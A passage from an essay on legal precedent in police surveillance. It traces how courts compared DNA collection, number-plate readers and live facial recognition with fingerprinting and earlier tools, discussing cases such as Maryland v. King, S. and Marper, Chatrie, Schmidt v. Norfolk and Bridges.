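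Scalia also looked at which records the computer searched. The FBI keeps profiles of known people in one collection and profiles from unsolved crimes in another. A search to establish who King was would have used the first collection. The system instead compared King's profile with the unsolved crimes, so it identified the 2003 sample rather than King. Maryland's own rules also suggested that the DNA was not used to establish identity. Officers did not need a new sample from someone whose DNA was already on file, and they could apply that rule only after establishing who the prisoner was.

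Kaye had drawn the same distinction in general terms shortly before the ruling. Authentication means checking that a prisoner is who he claims to be, while intelligence means searching for the source of a trace from a crime, and each needs its own justification. Kaye traces judges' confusion of the two to a 1992 appeal decision that used "identification" for both.

Scalia's dissent disputed the comparison with fingerprints. In Murphy's summary, it argued that police did not systematically compare new prisoners' fingerprints with prints from unsolved crimes, and that courts had never approved of their doing so. But Bertillon solved a murder in 1902 by searching his cards for the owner of a bloody print on broken glass, and by 2005 American fingerprint databases were producing at least 50,000 matches to crime-scene prints a year. The Cato Institute's *Another Close Fourth Amendment Decision*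 finds Scalia's attack on the identification theory devastating but his argument about fingerprints weaker.

Scalia seems to have been right about what Maryland did with King's DNA, and Kennedy was right that police also used fingerprints to solve crimes. But the comparison with fingerprinting doesn't justify taking DNA at arrest. Courts had accepted fingerprinting at arrest mainly because it established who a prisoner was, and according to Kaye, the Supreme Court had never explicitly approved even that. The majority was relying on a practice that everyone accepted but the justices had never properly examined.

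The fingerprint analogy probably mattered more in this decision than in any other in the history of DNA databases. Lower courts had disagreed about such laws, so the doubts were serious. Murphy reports that the federal government's lawyer, who supported Maryland, admitted at the hearing that no earlier case settled the matter. Rulings that allowed searches without suspicion dealt with people on parole or with purposes other than solving crimes, and King's case involved neither. The majority instead justified the swab as a booking procedure, like fingerprinting. It also helped that the swab was gentle, that 28 states already took DNA from at least some people under arrest, and that all fifty states backed Maryland in court. But without the comparison to fingerprints, the majority would have needed a different legal argument.

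Murphy was also troubled that the ruling set so few limits. Kennedy often mentions "serious" offences, but if DNA shows who somebody is, police have as much reason to swab a jaywalker as a robber. Scalia predicted that they would eventually take DNA after an arrest for any reason. His dissent, in a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, noted that fingerprinting had already spread in this way, from convicts to people under arrest, then to civil servants, immigrants and, in some states, everyone with a driving licence.

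### Lord Steyn and the Strasbourg judges

Nine years earlier, British judges had considered a related question, whether police could keep DNA and fingerprints after a case ended without a conviction. Parliament widened the power to take DNA in 1994. Statewatch's *Police can keep DNA of innocent people indefinitely* explains that in 2001 Parliament let police keep samples from people who turned out to be innocent. Two people from Sheffield challenged this. One, known as S., was eleven when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a harassment case against the other, Michael Marper, after he and his partner reconciled.

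The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their appeal in 2004. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, opened by praising modern technology in policing. He mentioned the street cameras of the 1990s and fingerprints, used since 1902, and presented DNA as the most dramatic advance so far. Neil Basu later used nearly the same list for face recognition.

The comparison shaped the speech, but the crime figures probably mattered more to the outcome. According to the summary in the European Court of Human Rights' *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), almost 6,000 DNA profiles that the old law would have required the police to destroy had matched crime-scene traces, in cases that included 53 murders and 94 rapes. Lord Steyn doubted that keeping the material interfered with private life, and thought any interference "very modest indeed". Baroness Hale disagreed, because little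 could be more private than a person's genetic make-up, but she agreed that the police had good enough reasons to keep it. Without the references to cameras and fingerprints, the Lords would still have had the crime figures and a recent Act of Parliament, and would very likely have reached the same result.

S. and Marper took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, where seventeen judges ruled unanimously in their favour in 2008. The judges considered cell samples, DNA profiles and fingerprints separately. Samples contain information about health. Profiles can reveal relatives and suggest ethnic origin, and the British government admitted that police had used them for both. Fingerprints contain much less information, and in 1996 another European human rights body had found that keeping them did not interfere with private life. The court reconsidered this and decided that keeping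 fingerprints did interfere with private life.

The comparison with DNA weakened the legal position of fingerprints, so the precedent chain ran in reverse, from the newer tool to the older one. The British government had described fingerprints as neutral and objective material. Once the judges considered permanent databases and automated searches, they saw a privacy problem in fingerprints too.

The judges objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" rule in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, which let police keep material forever from anyone of any age suspected of almost any offence. They did not forbid police databases altogether. No other jurisdiction in the Council of Europe, the group of states bound by the court, seemed to allow such retention. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted adults only if prosecutors had charged them with violent or sexual offences, and then for three years,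 with a possible two-year extension.

The Strasbourg judges also examined the crime figures more closely than the Lords had. By September 2005 the database held 181,000 profiles that police would once have had to destroy, and 8,251 of them, or 4.6%, had later matched DNA from a crime scene. The government did not show how many of these matches led to convictions. In most of its examples, a suspect's DNA matched a trace that was already on file, so police could have run one search and then deleted the profile. The judges accepted that the larger database had helped to solve crimes, but not that this justified keeping everyone's records indefinitely. Both the speech and the Strasbourg ruling came up again in Bridges.

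### DNA collection since the rulings

Britain rewrote its law with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which generally requires police to destroy cell samples within six months and to delete the profiles and fingerprints of most people who are never convicted. Police can keep the records of those charged with serious offences for three years, with a possible two-year extension, much as in Scotland. In 2020 the Strasbourg court went further in *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom*, ruling against the indefinite retention of a drink-driver's DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph without any real chance of review.

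The United States moved in the opposite direction. In 2018 California's Supreme Court relied on *Maryland v. King* to uphold a law broader than Maryland's. California's law covers everyone arrested for a felony and lets the laboratory start work before a judge has reviewed the arrest. In 2020 the Justice Department ended an exemption from DNA collection for most immigration detainees, and by 2021 the national database held 20 million profiles. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security had added more than 1.5 million profiles since the exemption ended. Many came from people held for civil immigration matters who faced no criminal charge.

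Some of Kennedy's reassurances are also less convincing now. He stressed that police looked at only 13 places in the DNA, which revealed little beyond identity, and that Maryland banned searches for relatives. The FBI raised the standard number to 20 in 2017. A year later, Californian police found the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer and rapist, by uploading crime-scene DNA to a genealogy website and tracing distant cousins. Such searches use hundreds of thousands of genetic markers and can lead police to people who have never given a sample to anyone.

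In November 2025 the Department of Homeland Security proposed wider powers to require DNA from people applying for immigration benefits and from the citizens who sponsor them, largely to check claimed family relationships. *Maryland v. King* offers little support for the proposal. Kennedy's opinion depended on a valid arrest and distinguished prisoners from ordinary citizens, who have a stronger claim to privacy.

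## Did number-plate readers follow from the same precedent?

The case for number-plate readers, the camera systems that read vehicle plates and check or store them, draws very little on the precedent of fingerprints or DNA. Their defenders had an easier argument available, because Britain has required cars to carry plates since 1904 so that officials can read them.

Judges in the leading American cases start from this point. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the city's 176 cameras, relying on cases about car journeys, security cameras and phone records. His 51-page opinion uses the word "fingerprint" only as part of a product name, which played no part in his reasoning. Flock Safety, which supplies the cameras, has a patented feature called "Vehicle Fingerprint" that records a car's make, type and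 colour, along with details such as roof racks and bumper stickers. Officers can search for these when they have only part of a plate, or none. The name is an exaggeration, since thousands of cars share a make and colour and anybody can peel off a sticker.

### An officer's eye and a beeper

The American legal defence of number-plate readers starts from the principle that an officer at the roadside may read any plate that passes. The Supreme Court extended this idea to machines in *United States v. Knotts* in 1983. Police in Minnesota had hidden a radio beeper in a container of chloroform and followed its signal to a cabin in Wisconsin, where they found a drug laboratory. The justices held that a driver on public roads has "no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another". They reasoned that anyone along the route could have watched the car go by, so the beeper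 only helped the officers follow what they were already entitled to see.

Flock cites *Knotts* in its legal defence, *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*. Courts also cite a 1986 decision about vehicle identification numbers, which held that people can't reasonably expect privacy in something the law requires them to keep in plain view.

This argument is convincing for one reading of one plate but less so for a database, because no police force could post officers at 176 spots day and night and have them remember every car. When the defendant in *Knotts* warned that the ruling would permit round-the-clock surveillance of anyone, the justices replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if the police ever ran such a dragnet.

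### From hot list to network

British government scientists developed the plate reader in 1976. A camera photographs the vehicle, software turns the characters on the plate into text, and a computer compares the text with a hot list of stolen or wanted vehicles. If it finds a match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the car, so the machine's role among the four degrees of delegation is to recommend.

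The strongest police case for plate readers rests on the hot list. In a British trial that began in June 2003, teams from 23 forces used the readers to choose which vehicles to stop. In just over a year they stopped 180,543 vehicles and arrested 13,499 people, or about one for every 13 stops. Consultants who evaluated the trial for the Home Office put the arrest rate at roughly ten times that of an average officer. This comparison overstates the cameras' advantage, because the teams spent their shifts stopping vehicles while an average officer has many other duties. Even so, officers could not have checked plates by hand at that rate.

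The alerts can also be wrong. One night in March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. The misread number belonged to a stolen truck, but Green was driving a Lexus. The officers in the patrol car could not read the plate clearly in the dark, but they radioed the camera's number to the dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. Another officer then stopped Green without checking the whole plate, assuming that the first officers had done so. Police held her at gunpoint, made her kneel and handcuffed her. A federal appeal court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful, and the city later settled for $495,000. Any of the several people involved could have prevented the arrest by comparing the plate's seven characters with those in the alert.

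Police then began to keep the readings, including those that matched nothing on the hot list. Britain opened a national database in 2006. Norfolk's system stores each photograph for 21 days, and an officer can enter a plate to find out where a car has been, or choose a camera and see every vehicle that passed it. Although the machine still only finds candidates, storage handed over a decision that the hot list had left to the police, namely whom to watch. The officers in *Knotts* had to choose a suspect before they could follow him, whereas police with a plate database can choose one after it has recorded everyone's car. The four degrees don't capture this change because they measure only who settles a case once it exists.

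Then police forces connected their databases. Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground* cites an advocacy group's count of more than 5,000 American cities and towns with Flock cameras. A town can now buy cameras to catch local car thieves, and officers elsewhere can search them for something quite different. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, describes a search that a Texas sheriff's office ran in May 2025 for a woman who, it said, had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared that she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. The search covered 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, such as Washington and Illinois, whose residents had no say in the search.

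This is close to Volokh's cost-lowering slope. Once the cameras and the network exist, one more search costs almost nothing, and the town that paid for the equipment may never hear about it. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, mentions numerous reports of officers using plate readers to stalk women. Tokson also notes that defenders cite studies suggesting the cameras reduce car theft.

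Some cities have given up plate readers after installing them. According to Tokson, more than 80 American cities have cancelled their contracts or declined to renew them. In Birmingham, England, residents discovered in 2010 that police had put up more than 200 cameras, mostly plate readers, around two largely Muslim districts. The police had presented the scheme as a general measure against crime, but the money came from a counter-terrorism fund. Although plate readers were already common on British roads, the residents did not accept these cameras, and the police took them down the following year.

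### The counter-precedent

While police were building these networks, the Supreme Court was narrowing *Knotts*. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers had attached a satellite tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for four weeks. The Court ruled against them because they had physically interfered with the car. Five justices, in two opinions, also thought tracking someone for so long invaded privacy even on public roads. Police had always been able to tail a car, but tailing one for a month took so many officers that they rarely did it, and people had come to rely on that.

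In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made this view a holding. Phone companies had given investigators records of which masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to, an average of 101 locations a day. By five votes to four, the Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and that the records let police reconstruct anyone's past movements without having suspected them at the time. The majority added that it was not questioning conventional tools "such as security cameras".

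That left open whether a shorter period would count. The Supreme Court answered this in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police had no suspect in the robbery of a Virginia credit union by a man, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to supply location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first provided anonymous data for 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google's service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres.

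Six justices agreed that this was a search, and three dissented. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, rejected the government's claim that two hours was too short to matter, because an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. A time limit also gives little protection when police can pick the most useful two hours from a record of everything. The Court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court.

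The government had relied on *Knotts*, but Kagan gave two reasons why it did not apply. The beeper in that case was rudimentary, as the Court had been careful to say in 1983, and it had followed a car on public roads, whereas a phone goes indoors with its owner. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property, found this reasoning unconvincing. He asked why following a man digitally for two hours invades his privacy if an officer may tail him for the same time.

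In his *Chatrie* dissent, Justice Samuel Alito cites *Maryland v. King*, the DNA case, among others to show that the Court examines the accuracy, cost and intrusiveness of each technology. He concludes that the law has to vary from one tool to the next, which is a reason to be wary of precedent chains in general.

Kagan's two distinctions support opposite conclusions about plate readers. A searchable record of every passing car is far more powerful than a beeper, but it covers only public roads. Police therefore compare plate readers to security cameras, while their opponents compare them to phone tracking, and much of the litigation is about which comparison fits better.

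### Norfolk and the rulings since

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, two drivers who had done nothing wrong, sued Norfolk over its number-plate cameras. In about four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. According to the Institute for Justice, the law firm representing them, the police chief said that drivers would struggle to go any distance in the city without passing a camera.

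Davis ruled for the city in January 2026. He allowed the two drivers to challenge the collection and storage of their data, but not searches of the database, because the police had never looked up either car. He still considered what a search could have revealed, and found it too little. The 176 cameras stood in 75 clusters across 66 square miles. They recorded a full match for each plaintiff's car two or three times a day, compared with 101 locations a day in *Carpenter*. The plaintiffs were among the 5% of drivers whom the cameras caught most often. On days with more than one sighting, the sightings were on average 45 to 50 minutes and at least 2.5 miles apart.

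Davis also distinguished a 2021 decision against Baltimore, whose police had hired planes to photograph about 90% of the city for some twelve hours a day. The planes could follow a person from door to door, though each person appeared only as a dot. Norfolk's cameras could not follow a car once it drove away. Davis wrote that plate readers might one day become too intrusive, but that in Norfolk the answer was "not today".

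This reasoning gives Norfolk an incentive not to add cameras. The city won because its cameras missed most of every journey, so each one it adds slightly weakens its legal position. Davis noted that a city with cameras on one street corner after another might get a different ruling. In most precedent chains, by contrast, the early steps make the later ones easier to defend.

In another part of the ruling, however, Davis took a 2025 Virginia law as some indication that the public considered plate readers reasonable within the law's limits. The law limits data storage to 21 days, restricts what police may search for and bars them from sharing data outside the state. Volokh's is-ought heuristic describes voters who infer from existing law what they ought to accept. Davis drew a similar inference about what the public did accept, although he insisted that courts must still check the legislature's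 work.

Schmidt and Arrington's appeal is now before the same court that ruled against Baltimore. Their lawyers filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* in April (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026). *Chatrie* came after Davis's decision and should help the two drivers, because it undermines the idea that collecting only a small amount of location data is not a search. It helps them less on the question of public roads.

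Other judges have since disagreed about what *Chatrie* means for plates. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) describes *United States v. Kyle*, in which a deputy in Tulsa looked up a car only because it had Californian plates. The deputy had seen no violation, but typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" when the system prompted for a reason. The search returned more than fifty sightings in several states from a month of data. Judge Sara Hill ruled that the search violated the Fourth Amendment. The facts were worse for the police than in Norfolk, because an officer had actually searched for the driver and had used a network much larger than one city's. But Reason also reports that the next day a Californian judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras, and that nearly all such cases have failed.

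In November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, declined to follow Hill. Lewis relied on the sentence from *Knotts* about movements from one place to another, and called each plate reading a "snapshot". Like Davis, he quoted a 2024 ruling on Richmond's cameras, which said that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold" for the technology. Judges have good reason to decide only the case in front of them, but this means a court can object to a comprehensive network only after somebody has built one.

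*Knotts* has therefore influenced court decisions on plate readers far more than fingerprinting has. It is harder to show that *Knotts* caused the cameras to spread. Norfolk, for example, installed its network in 2023 and cited *Knotts* afterwards to defend it.

### Britain's definition

In Britain, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 links plate readers to later tools. It required the government to write a code of practice for surveillance cameras, which it defined as closed-circuit television, automatic number-plate recognition and "any other systems for recording or viewing visual images for surveillance purposes". This wording was broad enough to cover cameras that Parliament hadn't considered, and in the Bridges case both sides accepted that it covered live facial recognition.

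The same Act deals with fingerprints and DNA in a separate part. It puts face recognition cameras in the same category as plate readers, although advocates of face recognition compare it to fingerprints. The rules on fingerprints and DNA require police to delete most innocent people's records, but police need only "have regard to" the camera code, and breaking it is not in itself unlawful.

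## How was face search defended, and did the courts accept the comparison?

British police began using live facial recognition without a statute written for it, so when a campaigner took them to court, both sides had to argue by comparing it with older tools. The police compared it with photographs and street cameras, which they could already use freely, while the campaigner compared it with fingerprints and DNA, which were subject to detailed rules.

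### A day on Queen Street

On 21 December 2017, South Wales Police parked a camera van on Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff. From 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., software compared passing faces with three watchlists. The first listed one person suspected of a serious crime, the second listed 382 people wanted on warrants, and the third listed 536 suspects, more or less everyone the force suspected of any crime in its area. The software reported ten possible matches with the 919 people listed. Eight were correct and two were wrong, and officers made two arrests.

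Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lived in Cardiff, said he had come within about ten feet of the van without seeing any sign about face recognition. He came across the cameras again the following March, at a protest outside an arms fair. He was not on any of the watchlists. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he asked the High Court to rule that the force was acting unlawfully.

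### What the judges took from the older tools

The barrister for the police began by pointing out that the force was fifty years old. Haddon-Cave and Swift, the judges in the 2019 case, also looked back fifty years, to a time when, they wrote, police could identify suspects largely by fingerprints or eyewitnesses. Since then police had gained DNA, closed-circuit television (CCTV), number-plate readers and mobile phone location records. Each had worried people, but "it was never seriously suggested" that police should go without them, as long as their use was lawful. The judges then introduced face recognition as "another new and powerful technology".

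The list covers only tools that police now use and leaves out schemes that people rejected, such as the cameras in Birmingham. It therefore can't show that objections never succeed, even though it implies that the only real question about a new police tool is which rules should govern it.

The same list also helped Bridges. The judges acknowledged that Parliament had passed specific laws on fingerprints, DNA and CCTV. Bridges's lawyers argued that face search was unlawful without rules comparable to those for fingerprints and DNA.

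The judges accepted the fingerprint comparison on one question and the camera comparison on another. The first was whether scanning a face interferes with private life at all. The police said scanning was much like taking a photograph in the street, which people expect. The judges disagreed because the software extracts information that can identify a person precisely, as fingerprints and DNA do. It made no difference that faces are visible in public, since the ridges on a fingertip are too.

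The second question was whether the police needed a new power from Parliament. On this question, the judges rejected the comparison with fingerprinting. Parliament had to authorize police to take fingerprints and DNA swabs because taking them by force would otherwise be an assault, but scanning a face involves no physical contact. The judges found it "no more intrusive than the use of CCTV in the streets", so the general duty of police to prevent and detect crime gave them enough power, as it did for CCTV and number-plate readers.

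Both answers can be right, because a scan can identify somebody as well as a fingerprint does without any physical contact. But the lack of contact, presented as an advantage in the second answer, also allows police to scan thousands of people who haven't agreed and may not know. The judges had noted this difference from fingerprints, but they decided that data protection law, the government's camera code and the force's own policies controlled the system well enough, and dismissed the claim.

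### Both comparisons fail on appeal

Bridges won the appeal in August 2020. The Court of Appeal's judgment, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), depended on whether the rules for using face recognition were clear enough to count as law. Each side had cited a precedent on that point.

Bridges relied on the Strasbourg ruling in *S. and Marper*, which had stopped British police from keeping innocent people's DNA and fingerprints indefinitely. The police relied mainly on the case of John Catt, a peace campaigner. Officers had recorded his presence at demonstrations in an "extremism database", and Britain's Supreme Court had held in 2015 that general data protection law and police guidance were enough to regulate those records. The officers had only noted what they saw Catt do in public, and the police argued that a face scan was similar.

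The appeal judges rejected the comparison with DNA retention because *S. and Marper* was about a blanket power to keep people's records indefinitely. The Cardiff system almost immediately deleted the data of anyone who didn't match, a feature the judges called crucial. The Strasbourg court had also left open in that case whether the British rules were clear enough to count as law, which was the point Bridges needed to prove.

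The judges rejected the police's comparison with photographs and CCTV for four reasons. Face recognition was new, and it captured large numbers of people, the vast majority of no interest to the police. Data protection law classed the information as sensitive, unlike an ordinary photograph, and a machine processed it automatically. The judges placed face recognition between the two precedents and accepted that the more intrusive a practice is, the more precise its rules must be. Only the first reason, novelty, will weaken as people get used to the technology.

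South Wales Police could not meet this standard because its documents didn't settle who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. One watchlist category, "persons where intelligence is required", could cover anyone who interested the police, and the force had no criteria at all for camera locations. The court's rejection of the CCTV comparison probably affected the result. Police don't have to say whom they hope to see before they put up an ordinary camera, so both gaps would have looked less serious if the court had treated face recognition as just another camera.

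Bridges also won on a point about bias. Public bodies in Britain must consider whether a policy might disadvantage people because of their race or sex, and the force had never had its software tested for this. One of its officers had reviewed 290 alerts from roughly a year of use and reported no sign of bias. Of those alerts, 208 (72%) were false, with a rate of 82% for women and 66% for men. The gap arose partly because the software kept matching passers-by to two women on the watchlists whose features were unusually generic. The officer could not work out how often innocent people in each group set off an alert, because the system had deleted everyone else's data. The manufacturer would not reveal what faces it had used to train the software. The Court of Appeal held that the police had to find out for themselves whether the software was biased, whatever the manufacturer's commercial reasons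 for secrecy.

The police's defeat was limited. The judges didn't order them to stop, and thought the two deployments had struck a fair balance. They considered the effect on Bridges negligible and gave it no extra weight because thousands of others had experienced the same thing, since the balance was "not a question of simple multiplication". The judges therefore considered scale when deciding how clear the rules should be, but not when deciding how much harm the scan had done. They explained that Bridges had complained about two particular days, and that a challenge to a general policy might have to take everyone into account.

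The appeal did not revisit whether the police had the power to use face recognition, since both sides by then agreed that they could do so without a new statute. The comparison with CCTV and number-plate readers failed as an argument about safeguards, but it remained the reason the police did not need new legislation. The precedent chain seems to have had its greatest effect here, because if the 2019 judges had decided that face search resembled fingerprinting in this respect too, the police would have had to wait for Parliament to legislate.

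### How the police won the next case

London's police force began testing live facial recognition in 2016 and using it regularly in January 2020, seven months before Bridges won. In 2024 it faced a legal challenge from Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom officers had stopped after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The force rewrote its policy during the case, so the judges considered the new version.

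The new policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at a hotspot for crime or missing persons, to protect an event or important infrastructure, and at a place where intelligence suggests a particular wanted or missing person will be. To find crime hotspots, the force lays a grid of hexagons over London, each 400 metres from corner to corner. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for its policing area. The policy also lists who may go on each kind of watchlist, and a senior officer must decide that every deployment is proportionate.

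Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the challenge in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* in April. They applied the Court of Appeal's decision in *Bridges* and found that the new policy adequately set out who could be put on a watchlist and where live facial recognition could be used. The safeguards were "materially different from those criticised in Bridges", according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026).

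The challengers argued that the hotspot rule hardly limited the police. Their expert first estimated that hotspots and the approaches to them covered 85% of London, and later reduced this to 62% by counting only roads and paths. The police replied that the hotspots where they could in practice set up cameras covered only 7.6% of the city. The judges refused to admit the expert's reports, because a policy can apply to most of a city and still be clear.

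Britain's equality regulator also asked the judges to reconsider how intrusive face recognition had become, but they were "not persuaded that the technology or any other material factor has changed significantly" since the Bridges case. Yet figures in the judgment show how much the practice had grown. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the London force ran 130 deployments and processed about 1.7 million faces. Its watchlists contained 15,537 people on average, about seventeen times as many as on Queen Street, and a typical deployment identified roughly nine of them.

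Like the judges in Bridges and in some of the American plate-reader cases, Holgate and Farbey declined to consider possible later uses, including what might follow from the permanent cameras recently installed in part of Croydon, in south London. The next court can still start from their ruling, which allows the gradual growth that the privacy nicks argument predicts.

The challengers also narrowed the case. They accepted that police could lawfully use live facial recognition in some form, and they didn't argue that London's use of it was disproportionate. The growth in numbers would have mattered most to that argument. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues stress that the ruling was only about whether the policy was detailed enough to have the quality of law.

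London's police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, drew a much broader conclusion. He said in the Metropolitan Police statement that the question was no longer whether to use the technology, but "why we would choose not to". That would put the burden of proof on the tool's opponents. The judges had not said this, and had stressed that they were not concerned with the merits of face recognition.

The force's results gave Rowley a better argument. Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026) reported more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with over 1,400 people charged or cautioned. Unlike the judgment, these figures bear on whether the tool is worth using, but they don't show how many of the suspects police would have found anyway. Rowley also told LBC, a radio station, that "clumsy regulation" could "strangle this at birth", although his force had by then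 been using the technology for about ten years. Thompson and Carlo said they would appeal.

### Vans first, statute second

The Home Office had meanwhile opened its consultation on a new law in December 2025. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, promoted it by calling facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". The police already had face recognition, so neither this comparison nor the history of older tools that opens the consultation document can have persuaded them to adopt it. In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the government proposed to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50, according to GB News' *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition thrown out*.

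In November 2026 the Home Office announced it would go ahead with a statute and a regulator. The decision gives Bridges part of what he had asked for in 2019, when his lawyers argued that a tool resembling fingerprints and DNA should have similar rules. The judges held that the law didn't require this. Parliament will decide how closely the new rules resemble those for DNA. But police forces already own the tool and have used it to make thousands of arrests, so refusing it outright would now mean giving up far more than in 2017.

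Scotland took these steps in the opposite order. Its national police force had planned to introduce live facial recognition, but in February 2020 a committee of the Scottish Parliament found no justification for investing in it, and the force shelved the plan. The same year, the Parliament created a biometrics commissioner, whose code of practice covers police photographs as well as fingerprints and DNA.

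This is some of the best evidence against a strong form of path dependence. Scottish police had also used fingerprints, DNA, street cameras and number-plate readers for decades, and they searched stored photographs by face, yet this history did not commit them to scanning crowds. But Scotland hadn't bought the equipment for a live system, so it gave up little by refusing one. The comparison suggests that owning the equipment matters more than having accepted fingerprints.

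### What does the officer decide?

British police have long promised that a person, not the software, makes the final decision. The government's camera code of 2013 advised that face recognition "should always involve human intervention" before any decision that adversely affects someone. In 2019 Haddon-Cave and Swift called the human eye an important safeguard. The appeal judges were more sceptical, at least on the question of bias, because people also make mistakes. They pointed out that judges have to warn juries how easily a witness can misidentify a stranger.

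Shaun Thompson's case shows what the promise can mean in practice. On 23 February 2024 he was walking near London Bridge station when the cameras' software wrongly matched him with his brother. The brother had been accused of seriously injuring Thompson, and a court had issued a warrant for his arrest for breaking bail conditions.

According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking the police records on his brother and seeing a copy of his passport photograph on his phone. The force later paid him a settlement, and he dropped his claim over the stop, so no court decided whether it was lawful.

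The safeguard worked in the sense that the officers examined the match, suspected a mistake and arrested nobody. Brothers can also look alike to a human witness, and talking to someone is a sensible way to settle a doubt. But the officers still stopped Thompson. He had to prove that the alert was wrong, when they might have been expected to find further reason to think it was right.

The current policy leaves room for this to happen again. An alert must not automatically lead to a stop and is not enough by itself to justify an arrest, but the "general expectation" is that officers will approach the person. The alert is formally a recommendation, but an officer who follows the usual practice will act on it, and so has more real authority over the arrest than over the stop.

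The force's figures fit this reading. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025, there were 12 false alerts, which flagged people who were not on the watchlist. Officers had no contact with the person in four cases and some kind of encounter in the other eight. Their check therefore prevented a third of the potential mistaken encounters, though 12 cases are too few for a reliable rate. None of the 12 led to an arrest.

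Whoever chose the threshold may have spared far more innocent people a stop than the officers who reviewed the alerts. The threshold was 0.60 when the cameras picked out Thompson, and the force raised it in two steps to 0.64 that July. False alerts fell from one in every 33,435 faces between January and early September 2024 to about one in 250,000 in 2025, when there were 12 among more than three million faces. Other changes may have contributed, since the force also rewrote its rules on watchlists and locations, but the threshold would only need to explain half of the improvement to have spared far more people than the officers did.

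### The American rule that a match is only a lead

American police mostly use retrospective search. In *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle of Georgetown University estimated that police could search the faces of half of American adults, more than 117 million people. At least 26 states let police search driving licence photographs or request such searches. Of the 52 agencies the researchers found using face recognition, only one had a policy expressly forbidding officers to track people for their political or religious speech.

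The study contrasted face search with the fingerprint and DNA databases that advocates of face search like to cite. The FBI had built those databases mainly from arrests and criminal investigations. In a very simple case of practical precedent, licence photographs brought in people who had never been in trouble and had been photographed only because they wanted to drive.

American police departments usually defend face search by citing a rule that a match is only an investigative lead, comparable to an anonymous tip, and that officers need something more before they arrest anyone. The rule sounds stricter than London's because investigators have days or weeks to check a lead, while an officer on a London street has only moments.

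Detroit's police broke this rule in the case of Robert Williams. In 2018 a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. Investigators submitted a blurred still from the security video, and the software returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The report stated in capital letters that the result was not a positive identification and not grounds for arrest. Detectives then put Williams's picture in a set of six and showed the set to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft, and she picked him out. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his family and held him for about thirty hours.

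The contractor's choice added almost nothing, though it looked like a second piece of evidence. If the real thief isn't in the database, the software still returns the closest lookalike, and anybody who compares the pictures with the same video is likely to choose that person too, much as the FBI's examiners chose Brandon Mayfield. A check that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a phone record or an alibi, is worth much more. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, its police agreed not to arrest people based on a face search alone, or on a face search followed only by a photo line-up.

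Other police forces have made similar mistakes. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after a face match. It also found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. That July, police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. The software had identified her as the suspect, and a detective who compared the suspect with her licence and social media photographs reached the same conclusion. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time.

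These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many wrongful arrests go unreported. But they show that a written rule about leads is not enough if investigators treat their own impression of a likeness as confirmation.

American judges have had few chances to rule on face search, partly because prosecutors rarely present the match itself in court. In *State v. Arteaga* in 2023, appeal judges in New Jersey ordered prosecutors to give a man accused of robbery details of the software that had picked him out, including its error rates. DNA evidence came with an estimate of how likely a chance match was, but the defence had to go to court to get anything similar for face search.

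Immigration agents now use face search in the street. The news site 404 Media revealed their phone app, Mobile Fortify, in June 2025. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares it with government photographs and returns a name and other details. By January 2026, agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago against the federal government.

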